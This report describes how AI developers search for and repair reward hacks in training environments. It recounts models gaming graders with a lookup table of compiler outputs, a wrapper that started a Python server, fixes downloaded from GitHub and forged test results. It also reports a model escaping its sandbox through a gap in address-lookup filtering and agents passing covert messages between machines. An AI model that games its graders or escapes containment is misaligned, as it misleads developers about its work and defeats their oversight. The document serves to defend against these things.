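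## Testing whole environments: what model developers do and find

Reports on three language models from late 2026 describe how developers look for reward hacks in an assembled training environment. Xiaomi attacked the environments for its MiMo-V2.6 model before training began. General Reasoning searched the rollouts of its Avalon-M1 model during training. Reflection tested its environments and also changed where it graded its Beam model's work. OpenAI now continuously tests whether its models can break out of their sandboxes.

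### Attacking environments before training

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi's developers cleaned their coding environments, cut off the network, and then ran a "hack agent", a model that tried to get the reward without doing the task. They gave it examples of hacks from earlier experiments, and it checked for those while searching for new ones. After each round, the developers improved the clean-up and ran the agent again. Later rounds kept exposing weaknesses, much as BenchJack kept finding exploits in patched benchmarks. The developers stopped only when the agent couldn't hack any of the environments.

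This can expose any chain that the agent manages to complete, even if nobody had noticed that the flaws could be combined. But some ways to hack the reward apparently remained. During training, a grading model checked for rollouts that relied on a leaked or outside answer and set their reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts. Each update used about 25,000 rollouts, so even 1% would mean 250 hacks.

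Reflection ran an adversarial agent on its command-line tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the agent had a full list of known types of reward hack, and Reflection discarded every task the agent hacked. Discarding a task avoids the risk of an incomplete repair, but a flaw in a shared harness would remain in the other tasks. Reflection also discarded tasks that a strong model never solved in a set number of attempts, which probably removed many impossible tasks.

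### Reading rollouts during training

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a model on 147 environments, with up to nine copies of it working together on a task. They audited the environments before training but found many kinds of flaw only later, in the rollouts. They ran automatic checks on 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts every one to three days.

The researchers checked for suspicious commands, such as ones that read the grader's files or downloaded code from a public site. They also checked for unusual scores, because identical scores across many rollouts often mean that a constant answer earns credit. For the three best rollouts in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work and examined what it did.

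They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many environments needed at least one fix of each type, so an environment can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed part of the reference answer | 60 |
| The solution was available elsewhere, or the grader trusted files the model could change | 14 |
| Work that should have been written from scratch relied on existing software | 15 |
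| The submission contained a table of outputs for public test inputs | 2 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| Technical failures ended rollouts early | 49 |
| A language model used as grader failed or gave no verdict | 11 |
| The grader made mistakes, or the task was broken | 34 |
| Task lists were unstable or contained empty prompts | 3 |
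| Ungraded input ended the rollout | 24 |
| The grader scored repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Copies of the model interfered with one another's files or grading | 24 |
| The environment hid results or blocked honest work | 23 |

The most common type of reward hack in the table needs only one flaw, which a reviewer could find by reading everything the environment sends back to the model. The table doesn't separate single flaws from chains, but two of the cases that Zarov and colleagues describe look like chains.

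### Repairing a property instead of a route

In one environment, the model had to write a Redis server, a kind of database, from scratch in Rust. It submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. An isolation tool in the grader should have prevented this, but the tool didn't work in that sandbox, and the grader silently ran the program with full access. A copy of Python also remained in the container, outside the folders where the system normally looks for programs.

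Working isolation would have stopped this submission, as would deleting Python or checking how the program was built. Each flaw was easy to accept or overlook. Continuing without isolation avoids losing a rollout to a technical failure, and a reviewer who typed `python` in the container would probably have seen an error.

Deleting Python would have stopped only this version. Other submissions were existing libraries copied under a new name, or C compilers that called the compiler already installed. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers "close the property, not the symptom", which here means ensuring that the program contains only new code and permitted standard libraries. For Rust, they now enforce this at build time by rejecting code that can start other programs, link to unapproved libraries or bypass the language's safety rules. If the checks are complete, they block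 every chain that hands the work to existing software, including chains that nobody has found.

In the second case, the model had to write a C compiler. It could see the test programs and use the standard compiler, gcc, which it needed for the last stages of building a program. To catch memorised answers, the environment also tested the submission on copies of the programs, but with only the names and spacing changed. The model ran gcc on every visible program and stored the outputs in a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289.

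This hack needed the visible programs, a source of correct outputs, and superficial alterations. The first two were part of the environment by design. More thorough alterations made the table fail on 98.6% of programs. Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every build.

Closing one route to a hack often led models to use another. After the researchers removed later commits from one set of software-repair tasks, 24 of 66 rollouts in an audit downloaded the project or the accepted fix from GitHub. Those rollouts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The repository's history and the network were parallel flaws, meaning either could expose the fix, so removing the history alone couldn't stop the hack.

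### Grading in a fresh environment

Reflection's first synthetic command-line tasks ran the grader in the model's own sandbox. The company found that this was generally not robust to reward hacking and moved the grader to a separate environment. To grade software repairs, it also takes only the submission out of the sandbox and tests it in an environment the model hasn't touched.

Running the grader on a separate machine from the model's sandbox breaks many chains at once, because they all require something the model changed in the sandbox to be present when the grader runs. Examples include a planted log, a replaced download program and an altered package. The harness copies none of these to the grader's machine, so developers don't have to list them in advance. In an attack graph, all these paths pass through the shared machine, so separating the grader from the sandbox blocks them with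 very few repairs.

The original BenchJack exploits give an idea of how much this would prevent.

| What the exploit used | Benchmarks | Would a fresh environment stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Files or programs changed in the model's sandbox | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench, FrontierSWE | Yes |
| Code, text or settings that the grader takes from the model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, NetArena, OSWorld | No |
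| An answer that the model could find | MLE-bench, WebArena | No |

The grader has to receive the submission, including anything hidden in it. When the task is to restore a deleted feature, Reflection rejects submissions that make unauthorised changes to the test configuration or to the way Python imports code. This check would probably stop the nine-line `conftest.py` but not a forged result printed by an ordinary source file.

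Leaked answers also go undetected, because a copied fix passes the tests on any machine. Reflection found that in some of its tasks, the model could freely open and take apart a program that was supposed to be a "black box". This is a simpler version of the leak in OpenAI's hidden-library task. The model may also remember the answer from its original training data. In a cricket-betting environment, the Avalon models won 61.8% of their bets, although the market's odds implied they would win 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues think the models may have remembered some results.

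A model could also get around the boundary through shared services. If its sandbox and the grader's container both install software from a server that the model can write to, the model could leave an altered package there for the grader. Starting a new container wouldn't help, because it would install the same package. A team that relies on separate grading therefore has to check what the sandbox and the grader's container share.

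### Adding a judge

When a software repair passes the tests, Reflection has a second model read the submitted code and the grader's code. If this judge finds a successful hack, the submission gets no reward, so a chain has to get past both the tests and the judge. The judge could catch a patch that forges test results, but it might miss a copied fix, which can look exactly like an original one. Xiaomi's grading model has a better chance of detecting copying because it also examines the rollouts and compares several attempts at the same task.

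A judge can discourage hacking without catching every case. Suppose a hack always passes the tests and the judge catches it 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, their average is 0.3 and training favours them. If the task is so hard that honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, training favours the hack. Training also favours whichever versions of the hack the judge misses, so the judge's catch rate could fall as training continues.

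### Mapping the paths to the reward

A team could combine these practices with computer security methods in a five-step procedure. The table applies the procedure to the invented environment with the shared results folder.

| Step | In the shared-folder environment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the model can read, write and influence | It can write to the folder that holds `tests.log` | Developers report doing this, but nobody has measured its effect separately |
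| 2. Record what each component assumes about the others | The parser assumes that only the harness writes summaries | Carried over from software verification |
| 3. Draw the paths from the model to the reward | The model can change the log, the parser reads the log, and the parser's result sets the reward | Carried over from attack graphs, with one published test on recorded hacks |
| 4. Try to earn the reward without doing the task | Save a false summary and leave the bug unrepaired | Published results from several developers |
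| 5. After each repair, repeat the old attacks and look for new ones | Print a false summary from the project's code instead | Published results from several developers |

The first step should include indirect influence. OpenAI's agents used folder names on a package server as messages, and Zarov and colleagues found answers leaking through error messages and other text that developers might not think of as access. Zarov's team starts by assuming that the model will use any ability the environment gives it. Since the team's models have nearly full control of the sandbox, the team trusts nothing inside it and keeps the reference answers and network rules outside it.

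The second step would have exposed the parser's assumption, which no component guaranteed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could record assumptions like the parser's and who is responsible for each.

The third step is easiest to do by working backwards from the reward. In the published test, Zheng and colleagues' tracing tool recovered most of the recorded chains in their collection. The resulting map of paths also shows which repairs would block several of them at once.

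For the fourth step, the team should run the attack through the same harness as training, because a substitute might not have the same flaws. The team should also submit empty, constant and deliberately failing work, which ought to score about zero.

No published study compares a team that follows all five steps with one that only attacks and repairs. A capable adversarial agent may work out much of the map by itself. The map is probably most useful for chains that the agent rarely completes, since a reviewer can see from it that two flaws connect without exploiting either.

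### OpenAI's containment tests

After removing its shared package server in July, OpenAI redesigned the network around its research sandboxes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. In network security terms, the company wanted a zero-day count of at least two. It also began using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

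Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack did not stop a model in training from escaping on 20 September. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model was doing an ordinary search task. When its searches failed, it used a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The model apparently needed only that one gap to get out, although OpenAI had said in August that it was still introducing the new controls.

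In October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would train without access to the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundaries. According to a news report on the tests, the testing agents found several ways to combine vulnerabilities, escape from a virtual machine and run code on the computer that hosted it. This is direct evidence that attacking an assembled system can expose chains of flaws.

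Agents in separate virtual machines could also pass messages through the hardware and storage they shared. In most of these tests, the researchers pointed the agents to a channel or gave them a method of encoding messages. The results therefore show that the channels existed, but not how likely a model is to find them during training. Hints are still useful to a defender because they can help a testing agent find a flaw it would otherwise miss.

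OpenAI was still running these tests in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes as the main protection during research, and the strongest models continually test them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. These measures limit the damage from a chain that the tests missed.

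Containment tests catch only some reward hacks, because a model can get reward it didn't earn without leaving its sandbox. Of the ten original BenchJack exploits, only the one for MLE-bench needed the internet. OpenAI would have to test its graders separately to find exploits like the other nine.

### Costs and limits

Strict checks sometimes reject honest work. Zarov and colleagues fixed 23 environments that blocked honest builds or hid results. Such mistakes can distort training, because a model that gets no reward for a correct solution learns to avoid whatever triggered the check. The researchers therefore repeat some measurements before blocking a submission.

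A strict safeguard can also create a new way to cheat. Zarov and colleagues considered stopping the grading with an error whenever the isolation tool failed, but decided against it because a model could then break the tool deliberately to avoid a bad grade. They record the failure and continue grading, which is safe only if their other checks catch what the isolation tool would have stopped.

Cutting off the network prevents many hacks but also stops a model from installing packages or practising online research. Installing packages can itself give a model the answer. In one of Xiaomi's early experiments, a model that had to fix a bug in PyTest installed a newer version and read the code. Xiaomi keeps the packages needed for building a project in the sandbox and blocks access to other versions. OpenAI built a large offline copy of web pages so that its models could still practise searching.

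Zarov and colleagues use more selective network rules. An environment can download what it needs during setup, then switch to stricter rules before the model's first command. The rules can allow a package site while blocking the project the model has to repair. They need to be written carefully, because a public server for Go packages supplies later versions of the same project, and copies under other owners' names may also contain the fix.

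The work also costs money and time. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading, or 12.7% of its $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget for the larger MiMo model, though this also paid for comparing the quality of honest solutions.

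Even expensive tests can miss a chain. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a chain each time it attacks an environment. If the chain exists in only one environment, five attacks on that environment will all miss it 77% of the time. If the same chain exists in 100 environments, one attack on each has a more than 99% chance of finding it at least once. Adversarial testing is therefore much better at finding flaws in a shared harness than in individual tasks.

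In an outside check of 2,698 of Xiaomi's MiMo coding tasks, Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on the main branch of the repository in 519 of them. It is unclear whether these tasks had gone through Xiaomi's hack agent. If so, the agent missed a simple leak in about a fifth of them. Otherwise, developers who reuse public environments can't assume that the publisher's own tests covered them.

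Zarov and colleagues call the model in training "the most thorough auditor", because it makes far more attempts than any separate tester. But by the time the model finds a chain, training may already have rewarded the model for using it. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to test the environment with first, though it can give a weaker one the environment's source code, a list of known hacks and many more attempts at each task.
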